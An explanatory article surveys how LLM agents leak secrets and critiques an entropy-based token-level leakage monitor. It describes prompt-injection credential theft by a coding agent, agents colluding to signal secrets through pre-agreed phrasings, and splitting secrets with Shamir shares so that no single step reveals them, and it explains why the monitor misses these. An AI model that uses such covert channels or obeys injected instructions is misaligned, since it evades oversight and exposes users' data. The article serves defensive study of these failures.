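# Covert coordination and divided secrets among AI agents, and the limits of token-level leakage monitoring

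## What can leak between agents, and how does deliberate leakage differ?

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop: it reasons about a goal, takes an action, reads the result and repeats this until the task is finished. Each action, whether a message, a tool call or another output, is called a step. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, lists four abilities that affect what agents can leak: using tools (programs such as a database or a mailbox), keeping a memory, planning, and exchanging messages with other agents. Much of this work requires passwords, access keys or private records. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a conventional application confines such secrets to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes, whereas an agent system adds a probabilistic planner, a persistent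 conversation, execution traces and messages between agents. Here, a secret means any information that some recipient of an agent's output is not allowed to learn.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of probabilities. This process is called decoding, and some developers now build monitors that score every token during it for signs that the model is copying out a password. This suits a model that repeats what it has read, but it is much less clear what such monitors can do about an agent that hints at a secret, splits it over several messages, or lets it influence an innocent-looking choice.

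A software company might run four agents in sequence, the arrangement *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used to test one such monitor. A planner divides the job, a researcher reads files and databases, a coder writes the program and an executor runs it. Each agent adds its output to a shared context, which every later agent reads. While looking for a configuration file, the researcher finds two secrets. One is the key to the customer database, 128 random bits that programmers would normally write as 32 characters. The other is in a board memo that settles a yes-or-no question, whether the owners will sell the company. An outside contractor reads the pipeline's final output and must not learn either secret.

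The secrets can leak in many ways. The executor can print the key in its final answer. The coder can put it in a message to the executor, pass it to an outside service as a tool-call argument, or save it to a memory that other agents share. Tools can return it in their results, and it can end up in logs or in the files that the pipeline produces. Logs deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do) and found security issues involving credentials in 520 of them. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints back into the model's context. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test tasks in which the model correctly redacts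 a credential in its visible reply, but the tool-call log still contains it.

### What AgentLeak measured

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on these channels. Its 1,000 scenarios are split evenly among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a task, a "vault" of sensitive fields (median 29) and a short list of the fields that the task requires (median three). Two domain experts had to agree on that list. Any other vault field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. Half the scenarios involve no attacker. In a quarter, an outsider has tampered with material that the agents read, and in the remaining quarter, the attacker controls part of the system.

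Five models ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 usable records. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked for leaks in three stages. They searched for marker strings they had planted, then for recognisable formats such as card numbers, and finally used a language model to judge whether a passage paraphrased a protected fact. The last stage found 82% of the detected leaks. The design has seven channels, but the large-scale figures cover only final answers, messages between agents and shared memory.

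Adding a second agent made final answers leak less often, in 27.2% of runs instead of 43.2%. But messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of two-agent runs, and shared memory leaked in 46.7%. Across all channels, 68.9% of two-agent runs leaked. In 2,076 runs, an internal channel leaked but the final answer did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations. This understates the result, because 41.7% is the share of all two-agent runs, including those with no leak. An audit of final answers would miss about 60% of the runs that did leak.

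The gap varied a good deal. It was 62.4% of runs in healthcare and 24.6% in corporate work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its final answers and 28.1% of its messages, GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%. Attackers seem to have mattered little: messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. (El Yagoubi and colleagues elsewhere credit attacks with roughly doubling the rate, because a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks gave only 28 to 35%. Their full data do not bear that out.)

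A leak in this sense is often only a breach of good practice. If a scheduling agent sends a patient's whole history to a colleague that needs only the appointment date, AgentLeak counts it as a leak, even though no outsider has seen anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues say this explicitly and argue, reasonably, that over-sharing breaks the legal principle of data minimisation and gives a later intruder more to steal. The 68.9% figure therefore measures how often agents over-share, whether or not an outsider learns anything.

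Ordinary output filters don't reduce leakage through the internal channels. On a separate set of scenarios without attacks, an output sanitiser cut leakage in final answers from 48% to 1%, but leakage in messages and memory stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore built a prototype that masks unneeded vault fields in messages and memory writes too. Over 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents had good reason to share data. In 50 further scenarios, stricter settings that prevented all sharing of sensitive data between agents lowered task success to between 35% and 65%.

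A sanitiser could spare legitimate sharing by checking who is about to receive the data. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested this on 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios, with teams of up to ten agents. The sanitiser reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% and let through 94.1% of the authorised disclosures, while a filter that masks everything sensitive let through only 20.5%. A sanitiser can mask only what a detector has recognised as secret, and in 95.5% of the remaining unauthorised disclosures the detector had missed the protected value.

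The models tested in *AgentLeak* are now old, but newer ones still leak. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 936 office tasks to twelve combinations of model and agent software and counted the tasks in which protected information reached an outside party who should not have had it. The rate ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tasks were hard cases, because Guo and colleagues worded them to invite over-sharing and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked. Longer conversations also increase leakage. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, had pairs of smaller open-weight models cooperate on a task, and leakage rose up to threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six.

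### Passive leakage, extraction and strategic leakage

Most of these leaks are passive, meaning that nothing in the system was trying to reveal the secret. A model reproduced a fact from its context because the fact was available and seemed useful. In the example, the coder pastes the database key into a configuration file because the program needs a key and this one is available. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar leaks in a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, which used twelve routine tasks and no attacker. None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

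Passive leakage also tends to be easy to recognise once someone looks in the right place. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 179,098 instances and pairs for protected values that someone could reconstruct, either by inference from text that did not disclose them or by combining two channels or two agents' views. They confirmed no reconstruction. The secrets leaked whole, as a value or a plain paraphrase. This result comes from one set of workflows in which nobody had asked the agents to hide anything, and it would be a mistake to expect the same of agents with a reason to split up a secret.

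Extraction differs in that an outsider wants the secret and uses the agent to fetch it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes a typical case. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent issues in a software project. The outsider has hidden instructions in one of the issues, and the agent follows them, reads the developer's cloud credentials from disk and sends them to the outsider through a web request. In the simplest version, the agent sends the credentials as plain text. The logs show only tool calls that seem normal.

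In strategic leakage, an agent uses its behaviour to convey a secret without being noticed. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) gives the example of a personal assistant on someone's device that delegates a routine task to an agent in the cloud. If the assistant is compromised, or colludes with the cloud agent, it can vary its messages according to whether a private record contains a certain diagnosis. The diagnosis never appears in the messages, and the task still gets done. This is a new instance of the problem of stopping a program from passing on the information it holds, which Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973. In the software pipeline, the board memo is the natural target. The coder can reveal whether a sale is planned without mentioning it, by varying some feature of its output that the contractor knows to look for.

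*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists what an agent with a hidden malicious tendency needs to leak a secret: access to the secret, an event that triggers the behaviour, the authority to act, a permitted route to the outside, and an adversary who can receive or decode the result. The leak fails if any of these is missing. Passive leakage needs no such adversary, because anyone who happens to open a file containing a key can read the key.

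| | Passive leakage | Extraction by an outsider's prompt | Strategic leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the aim? | Nobody | The outsider | The agent, on an attacker's instruction or for an objective of its own |
| Is there a cooperating reader? | No, and none is necessary | The outsider waits for the result | Yes, one who can interpret the signal |
| Does the secret appear literally? | Usually, or as a plain paraphrase | Usually | Often not, or only in pieces |

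The last two columns can overlap. An outsider can plant text that tells an agent to disguise what it sends, which makes the leak extraction by origin and strategic leakage by form. A monitor that sees only the output has to detect the leak by its form, but the origin matters for prevention. If the concealment comes from an attacker's instruction, a defender may be able to catch that instruction on its way in. If it comes from an objective the agent acquired in training or is pursuing in its current task, there may be no suspicious input to find.

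Tapwal, Kumar and Maple draw the contrast between passive and strategic leakage in the limitations appendix to their May 2026 paper. They write that their monitor mainly models "passive leakage emerging from generation dynamics", and that token-level monitoring alone may not capture goal-directed concealment, covert communication, the deliberate division of a secret across steps, or collaboration in which agents encode information in the meaning of their messages. They did not test agents that do these things intentionally. They fairly present these cases as outside their claims, but do not indicate how likely or serious they are.

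### Two meanings of "policy"

For those cases, Tapwal and colleagues suggest "richer semantic, behavioural, or agent-policy-aware defences" that work above the decoding layer. They do not define "agent-policy-aware". The word "policy" has two established meanings, which lead to quite different defences.

In computer security, a policy is a set of rules about who may learn or do what. Lahjouji and Colaco use the word this way when they describe systems that label data and use a policy to decide where it may flow. A policy-aware defence checks each release against the rule that the contractor may not learn about the sale, so it doesn't have to guess what any agent intends. However, someone must have written that rule, and the defence needs a way to tell whether a given output depends on the memo.

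In machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, a policy is an agent's tendency to choose certain actions in certain situations. When Sharma and colleagues mention work that "trains the policy" to respect privacy norms, they mean the model's behaviour. A defence of this second type would test whether the coder acts differently when the memo reads yes than when it reads no. This is the central question in strategic leakage, but the defender can rarely answer it from one output and needs many runs or access to the model's internals.

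The phrase "agent policy" suggests the second, behavioural meaning, but Tapwal and colleagues list "behavioural" defences separately, which would make that meaning redundant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses "policy" in both senses within a few paragraphs, so the ambiguity is not unique to them. It seems best to distinguish a security policy from a behavioural policy and treat them as two separate things that a defence might have access to.

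### How much has leaked?

Searching for the key's 32 characters gives a yes or a no. Once a secret can leave in hints or pieces, a defender needs a measure that does not depend on the form the leak takes, and information theory supplies one. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before seeing anything. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

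H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the database key, with 2¹²⁸ equally likely values, has 128 bits. Whether the sale will happen has an entropy of 1 bit if the contractor thinks the chance is 50%, but 0.47 bits if the contractor thinks it is 10%, because the contractor is then less uncertain.

Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces that uncertainty. For a secret S and a message M,

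I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M),

where the last term is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the message. Suppose a sale is as likely as not, and that the contractor, having read the executor's report, can guess right nine times out of ten whichever way the decision went. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the report has given away 0.53. A guess that is right half the time means zero, and certainty means the full bit. Nothing in the calculation asks whether the report contains the word "sale".

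Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply this measure to agents that work in a row. They define the pipeline's leakage as the mutual information between its final output and the private data of all the agents together, and argue that limiting each agent's leakage separately does not keep the total small. The measure is hard to calculate for real text because nobody can list the probabilities of every possible report, so they estimate it with an additional neural network that learns to tell true pairs of output and private data from shuffled ones.

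One bit can reveal the entire secret about the sale, but it only halves the number of candidate keys, from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹²⁷, which is of no use to a thief. Suppose each message leaks a tenth of a bit and the messages are related only through the secret. The contractor then needs at least 1,280 messages to obtain the key and at least ten to be certain of the sale. The contractor may not need certainty, since a tenth of a bit can raise the chance of guessing correctly about the sale from 50% to 68%.

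## How does a token-level monitor work, and what does it assume?

A monitor can't calculate mutual information for every word an agent writes, so it needs a sign of leakage that is easier to compute. Tapwal and colleagues use the model's certainty about its next token. Many continuations are plausible when a model writes freely, but only one is right when it copies a password from its context, and a model that copies well gives that one nearly all the probability. PRISM, their monitor, checks for this rise in certainty and tries to stop the output before the password is complete.

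Older secret scanners also use entropy, but they measure it in the text rather than in the model that writes it. *detect secrets*, the scanner that Yelp (2018) built for source code, looks for known key formats and for strings whose characters seem random. By default, it flags strings in the base-64 alphabet when their entropy exceeds 4.5 and hexadecimal strings when it exceeds 3.0. Yelp acknowledges that this misses bad passwords, because they aren't random. A well-made key is unpredictable as a string, but a model that has the key in its context can predict each next piece of it, so PRISM looks for low entropy in the model's predictions.

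### From tokens to a risk score

After each token, PRISM computes 16 features. Some describe the text so far, and others come from the model's probabilities, its internal activations or its attention (how strongly it draws on each part of its input). Training gave seven features a weight of zero. The other nine make up the score:

| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier pattern | Whether the text matches a structured format, such as an email address or a key | 0.883 |
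| Divergence | Half certainty (one minus entropy), half the combined probability of the three likeliest tokens | 0.778 |
| Low entropy | How certain the model is of its next token | 0.554 |
| Tool usage | Whether the agent called an external tool | 0.274 |
| Unsafe tokens | The total probability of credential-like tokens | 0.237 |
| Repetition | Whether the token has just occurred | 0.210 |
| Trajectory trend | The share of steps so far at which the risk score rose | 0.188 |
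| Credential style | Whether the text matches key formats or related keywords | 0.158 |
| Semantic density | The share of nearby tokens that are credential-related keywords | −0.072 |

PRISM multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 2.195. A logistic function turns the total z into a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If every feature is zero, the score is 0.10. Below 0.30, PRISM lets the token through. From 0.30 up to 0.60, it replaces the token with a mask. At 0.60 or above, it writes a redaction marker and halts the agent's output. Features range from 0 to 1, and the positive weights add up to 3.28. A halt requires a weighted sum of about 2.60, so no single feature can cause one, and most of the positively weighted features have to be present together. When the agent has finished, PRISM also compares its output with hashes (one-way fingerprints)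 of eight-character fragments of the registered secrets.

The zero-weight features include the overlap between the output and its source material, and the share of attention on private sources. Tapwal and colleagues explain that these varied too little in the training data to be informative, and removing all seven changed none of the results. As tested, PRISM therefore detects leaks from what the text looks like and the model's confidence, without using where the text came from.

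The weights were trained on 195 tasks with healthcare secrets and then applied unchanged to tasks with payment secrets. Changing the type of secret was sensible, because a classifier trained and tested on the same keys could have just memorized them.

### Why each agent gets its own monitor

A separate copy of PRISM checks each agent's output before it enters the shared context. The argument for this is that small risks add up. Suppose a secret enters the context at agent i in a pipeline of K agents, and each later agent copies it with probability d. One agent refrains with probability 1 − d. If the agents behave independently, all K − i later agents refrain with probability (1 − d)^(K − i), so the chance that at least one copies the secret is

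P = 1 − (1 − d)^(K − i).

With d = 0.1 and three later agents, this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If the agents' probabilities differ and d is the lowest, the formula gives a minimum.

If the agents tend to leak on the same tasks, the true probability that at least one leaks is lower than the formula, which assumes independence, suggests. In the extreme case, where all three copy the secret or none does, it is 10%. Tapwal and colleagues call the independence assumption conservative because one agent's copy makes the next agent more likely to copy as well, but a second leak doesn't change whether at least one agent has leaked.

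They also report that the leak rate rose steadily as they lengthened the pipeline from one agent to four, but they give no numbers. The AgentLeak results are a good reason to monitor every agent's output, but they don't show that longer pipelines leak more to the outside, since final answers leaked less often with a second agent.

### The entropy theorem

Tapwal and colleagues support their choice of signal with a theorem. Suppose the model gives the next token of the secret a probability of at least q, where q is more than an even share of a vocabulary of V tokens. Then the entropy H of its next-token distribution satisfies

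H ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) log(V − 1), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The proof starts from the case where the secret's token has probability q. The model's uncertainty is then greatest when the remaining 1 − q is spread evenly over the other V − 1 tokens. Uncertainty about whether the secret's token comes next contributes h(q) to this maximum. Uncertainty about which other token comes instead contributes (1 − q) log(V − 1), because it arises only in the fraction 1 − q of cases. Raising the probability of the secret's token above q lowers the maximum.

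Dividing by log V puts the bound on a scale where 1 means total uncertainty. For V = 32,000, the scaled bound is about 0.131 at q = 0.9 and 0.248 at q = 0.8. The paper's values, 0.153 and 0.254, are slightly too high. The error matters little because the average for leaked outputs, 0.094, is below both the printed and the corrected values.

A more serious problem is that Tapwal and colleagues treat low entropy as evidence of faithful copying, when the theorem shows only that faithful copying implies low entropy. They conclude that the models copied the secrets with over 90% fidelity because 0.094 is below the bound for q = 0.9. This does not follow, since a model that splits its probability evenly between two words has a normalised entropy of only 0.067, even though neither word has more than a 50% chance.

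Low entropy is also normal in harmless text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672. PRISM's line for q = 0.8 is at 2.58 in the same natural-log units, so at least 80% of these harmless tokens fall far below it. Typical low-entropy tokens were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, many of which a coding agent also writes. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the least uncertain 60% of reasoning tokens contributing almost nothing to the total entropy.

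A stricter threshold would not separate the two cases. To copy a ten-token password correctly nine times out of ten, a model must get each token right about 99% of the time, which lowers the bound to 0.16 in the same units. Half of the tokens Wang and colleagues measured are still well below this bound.

The training that turns a raw model into an assistant increases the overlap. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports that this training cuts the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The number usually shrinks further as the answer goes on. A monitor that uses only entropy may therefore have trouble distinguishing an assistant well into a routine report from a model copying a key.

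This overlap appears in PRISM's own data. Clean outputs had an average normalised entropy of 0.183, against 0.094 for leaked ones, and the standard deviation in each group was 0.14, larger than the gap between the averages. Tapwal and colleagues write that PRISM intervenes when entropy drops below 0.254, but the average clean output is already below that threshold. The rest of the score protects clean outputs from intervention, above all the requirement that the text look like a credential.

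The theorem covers only the secret's own tokens, not the words before them, so it doesn't establish that entropy falls before a leak begins. The paper also describes the fall in entropy as an early warning, but in its example leak, copying begins at about token 16 and entropy crosses the threshold at about token 20. That is early enough to save most of the password, though the leak has already started.

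Studies of memorised training data give mixed evidence for PRISM's signal. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports lower entropy while a model recites a memorised passage, which supports the signal. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that entropy in the five tokens just before such a passage was higher than at the start of outputs that contained none. This second result does not support the idea that certainty builds up before the passage begins, though it may not apply to a model that copies from its context, since that model does not have to recall the text from training.

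### What the benchmark found

The test had 2,000 synthetic tasks in 13 attack categories, from routine configuration reviews to direct requests for credentials. The agents were small models with six tools and a simulated company repository containing 40 secrets. Llama 3.1 8B planned, Gemma 2 9B did the research, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote code and Mistral 7B executed. A task counted as a leak if the final output contained any of the secrets in plain text.

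Without a defence, 71.2% of tasks leaked. Pressure made little difference to the rate, which was 70.4% for mostly benign requests and 73.5% for explicit attempts at extraction. Tapwal and colleagues observed no leaks with PRISM. With the best alternative, a span tagger (a model trained to mark sensitive stretches of finished text), 15.0% of tasks leaked.

| Defence | Tasks that still leak | Recall as printed | Share of leaking tasks fixed (recalculated) | Outputs left unmodified |
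|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | – | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 63.1% | 0.081 | 11% | 98.6% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 49.3% | 0.280 | 31% | 79.0% |
| *detect secrets* | 43.3% | 0.279 | 39% | 97.5% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 19.2% | 0.520 | 73% | 37.9% |
| Span tagger | 15.0% | 0.562 | 79% | 99.6% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.712 | 100% | 89.3% |

Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches, so 0.712 looks odd beside a leak rate of zero. Tapwal and colleagues describe this figure in one place as the share of leaking tasks on which the token monitor fired, and in another as a count of suspicious passages instead of tasks. But for eight of the nine defences, the printed recall is exactly the undefended leak rate minus the defence's own. For the span tagger, that is 0.712 − 0.150 = 0.562. The printed recall therefore seems to be the fall in leaks as a share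 of all tasks, including the 576 that never leaked. Dividing by the leaking tasks alone gives the fourth column, which makes every defence look better, and the span tagger much better.

Tapwal and colleagues report no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. 30.8% of the clean tasks had risk scores between 0.65 and 0.75, where PRISM is supposed to halt. They write that PRISM sanitised these outputs without a full halt, but that contradicts the stated rule, and altering a clean output is still a false positive. In a separate test on 200 tasks, only 86.4% of PRISM's alarms were correct.

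PRISM also seems to have altered too few outputs to account for the drop in leaks. Without it, 1,424 tasks leaked, but with it only 214 outputs (10.7%) were different, so about 1,200 leaks must have disappeared from outputs that PRISM did not change. Perhaps it stopped an earlier agent, so that no later agent fetched the secret. When Tapwal and colleagues traced 25 interventions through the pipeline, 18 occurred at the planner, which had not yet seen any secret and so could not have been copying one. They interpret these interventions as a sign of risky intent. A pipeline with a truncated plan may also avoid leaks by failing to complete the task. The benchmark would not reveal this, because it measures whether outputs were modified, not whether tasks succeeded.

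Even the reported figure of zero leaks is doubtful. PRISM gave 457 tasks a score below 0.30, the range in which it lets everything through. At most 399 of those can have been clean, because the other 177 clean tasks scored in the halting range. So at least 58 tasks that leak without a defence should have passed, and the check against hashed fragments caught nothing that the token monitor had missed. Either those tasks happened not to leak on the defended run, or some of the counts are wrong.

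The comparison omits an obvious baseline, a filter that deletes every exact match to a registered secret from the output. PRISM's final check already uses a list of these secrets, so the filter could use the same list. It would score 0.0% by definition, because a leak is defined as a plain-text match. PRISM might still do better on unregistered secrets, or by stopping a key halfway, but the benchmark doesn't isolate either advantage. The language-model judge is a weak baseline because its results match those of a simple rule-based filter to the last digit, and it took half an hour per task on average, compared with 5.5 milliseconds for PRISM.

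Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, so Tapwal and colleagues also ran PRISM on seven text features alone. The reported leak rate is 1.4% of 200 tasks, or 2.8 tasks, which is not a whole number. The reported recall of 0.947 is consistent with catching 18 of 19 leaks, so the difference from the full version may be a single leak. (The figures for the classifier's held-out test don't match either. One error among 59 outputs would mean 98.3% accuracy, but the reported figure is 95.7%, which fits one error among 23.) The text-only version had a slightly better combined score for precision and recall than the full version, 0.947 against 0.927. When they removed the main text features instead, PRISM missed four of 26 leaks. On this evidence, the text features contributed at least as much to detection as the entropy signal on which the method is based.

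PRISM may well catch most plain copying of keys by small models, quickly and with little compute. The exact figures for leaks and false alarms need replication before anyone relies on them.

### Does evasion have to cost something?

Tapwal and colleagues argue that an adversary who avoids the entropy signal needs more text to convey the secret, and that the longer output should itself raise the risk score. By the theorem, keeping the model's entropy above some level lowers the probability of writing each token of the secret correctly. The paper puts the necessary length at no less than a constant times H_s / log(1/(1 − q*)), where H_s is the entropy of the secret and q* is the highest fidelity compatible with the chosen level. It does not prove this bound.

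The core argument is right for an agent that has to write out the password itself. If entropy stays above 0.248 throughout, the agent has less than an 80% chance of outputting each token of the secret correctly, so it gets a whole ten-token password right less than 11% of the time. The adversary must then tolerate errors or repeat the password.

The argument is weaker for disguised secrets. Tapwal and colleagues applied eight simple reformattings to the secrets, and PRISM still flagged at least 95.9% of them under each one, while most of the other methods fell below 10% on at least one. They attribute this to the model's uncertainty, which they expect to collapse however the characters are arranged. But they appear to have reformatted secrets in existing text without asking a model to generate the disguised version. PRISM's average risk score varied by less than 0.003 across the eight conditions,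 as one would expect if the token probabilities had stayed the same. The test therefore shows little about an agent that disguises a secret as it writes, and the paper elsewhere lists encoding and fragmentation as outside its scope.

Tapwal and colleagues argue that if an agent's output differs in meaning from the secret, it does not contain the secret, so the defence has succeeded. This argument assumes that the reader takes the message at face value, and it fails if the reader and sender share a convention for encoding the secret.

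The board memo from the software pipeline is such a case. If the coder and the contractor have agreed beforehand which of two ordinary phrasings will mean that a sale is planned, the contractor learns the full bit from the coder's usual report, and no one else learns anything about the sale. The phrasing gets its meaning from their agreement, which a monitor that examines only tokens has no access to.

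Neither of the predicted effects occurs here. The output is no longer than before. The theorem defines fidelity as the probability of the secret's tokens, and since none of them needs to appear, it places no limit on entropy. The token probabilities also provide no useful evidence of the signal. If the model would normally use either phrasing, its entropy at that word looks normal. If the memo determines the choice, entropy drops at that one word, but half the words in the text may be just as certain.

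For longer secrets, high entropy helps the sender. Wherever a model could plausibly continue in several ways, the choice between them can carry information, and the theory of steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones) can be used to calculate how much. PRISM classifies this kind of text as low-risk.

### What the monitor takes for granted

PRISM assumes that a leak reproduces the secret in recognisable form and that its reader has no private agreement with the sender. Research on training data had already shown that literal matching is too narrow. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) blocked every verbatim copy during decoding and found that the model still produced the content in altered form. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam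 search* (2026) therefore estimates how likely a model is to produce any text within a set distance of the original.

Secrets can leave a trace even in unrelated text. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. Everything in a model's context slightly shifts its output probabilities, so the PIN affected which numbers it produced. The attacker had a copy of the model and knew the prompt apart from the PIN, so they could calculate how likely the observed list was under each candidate PIN and pick the one that made it most likely.

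Bhardwaj and colleagues could distinguish between four possible PINs and a no-PIN control from a single list 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The figure stayed above 73% after they discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number one digit away. With about 20 filtered lists, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, where each PIN had 10,000 possible values. The right PIN was among the top five guesses for 36 of the 50.

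No agent here intended to signal anything, so this is passive leakage without reproduction, a combination that PRISM's design leaves out. A well-equipped reader can detect the leak without any agreement with the sender, but only if the model's output varies. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers between 1 and 10, the model gave nearly the same list every time and identification fell to chance. So the PIN leaked where the model was uncertain, and PRISM treats uncertainty as a sign of safety.

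The attack is limited, though. It worked on structured numbers, and scoring the lists with a different model gave much poorer results. When searching all 10,000 candidates, the attack recovered one of six PINs on Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six on OLMo-2-7B. A defence at the decoding layer can also help by blurring the signal instead of detecting it. When Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the scores of number tokens, exact recovery fell from four of six PINs to one, and to none with stronger noise, but the noisy runs also used a more compressed version of the model.

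These results also count against the assumption that the evidence lies within one output. Each copy of PRISM scores one agent's text, and the final check also works on one output at a time. A four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits of entropy, so 20 lists can reveal at most two-thirds of a bit each on average. In trials with 12 PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered none exactly from one list or from three, but recovered half from 20. A monitor that judged each output separately, and flagged only those that allowed exact recovery, would pass the first few. An agent that divides a secret on purpose can hide it even better, because secret sharing, a standard cryptographic technique, makes each part useless without the others.

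PRISM also treats every appearance of a secret as a leak, whoever receives it. That is reasonable for an API key in a final report, but agents often have to enter a password. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on signing in to fictional services, pairing each phishing page with a genuine one. The agent types the same password in both cases, so the characters alone cannot show which login is a leak. The models gave account details to the wrong recipient in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) of phishing cases. Giving GPT-5-mini the intended recipient's official domain and telling it to compare that with the page's address cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% and increased the number of genuine logins it completed.

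## Can a secret be divided so that no single step reveals it?

Yes, an agent can spread a secret over several steps. In the extreme case, each step alone has zero mutual information with the secret, but a reader who has all the steps can recover it exactly. There are three ways to divide a secret, and they leave a monitor with quite different evidence.

Plain fragments are pieces of the secret itself. The coder in the software pipeline could split the database key's 32 characters across four messages, eight in each, so that every fragment carries 32 of the key's 128 bits. Someone with three fragments has only about 4.3 billion possible keys left, and trying them all is feasible if the database doesn't lock them out.

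Secret shares are numbers that the sender computes from the secret and some random numbers, so that anyone with fewer shares than required learns nothing about the secret. If the coder sent four shares instead of four fragments, and all four were required to recover the key, someone with three could not rule out any of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

The reader can infer the secret from several harmless facts, even though none of them contains it or a coded version of it. Each is a true statement that an agent could properly give out. A hiring freeze, an early audit and a new law firm on the list of suppliers might be enough for the contractor to work out that the owners plan to sell.

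### Shamir's threshold scheme

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) wanted to protect cryptographic keys. A single copy can be lost in a computer failure, but each extra copy gives thieves another target. He began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. If they use padlocks, then for every possible group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

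Shamir's (k, n) threshold scheme uses arithmetic to divide a secret into n pieces. Any k of them are enough to recover it, but k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely.

In the simplest case, the secret is split into two shares, and both are needed to recover it. Suppose the secret is 5, out of the eleven numbers from 0 to 10. The sender picks a random number from the same range, say 3, as the first share. The second share is the secret minus the first, 5 − 3 = 2. Adding the two shares gives back 5. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means adding or subtracting 11 whenever a result falls outside the range.

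The first share reveals nothing, because the sender chose it without regard to the secret. The second does depend on the secret, but someone who sees only the 2 has these possibilities to consider:

| If the secret is | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first share must be | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each possible secret matches exactly one value of the first share, and the sender was equally likely to pick any of those values. A reader who thought all eleven secrets equally likely before seeing the 2 should still think so. Both shares together determine the secret, so they reveal log₂ 11, about 3.46 bits.

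Shamir's scheme lets any k of n pieces recover the secret. It uses the fact that two points determine a line, three a parabola, and k points a polynomial of degree k − 1. The sender picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret and hands out its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on, modulo a prime number larger than both the secret and n. With the secret 5, the prime 11 and k = 2, the polynomial might be 5 + 9x, which gives the pieces 3, 1 and 10. Any two pieces determine the line, and its value at zero is 5. A single piece doesn't narrow down the secret, because exactly one line connects it to each possible secret.

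All of this depends on the random numbers really being random. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, gives a formula for how much leaks when they aren't. If X is equally likely to be any of |G| values, and Z is an independent number added to it, then

I(X; X + Z) = log |G| − H(Z).

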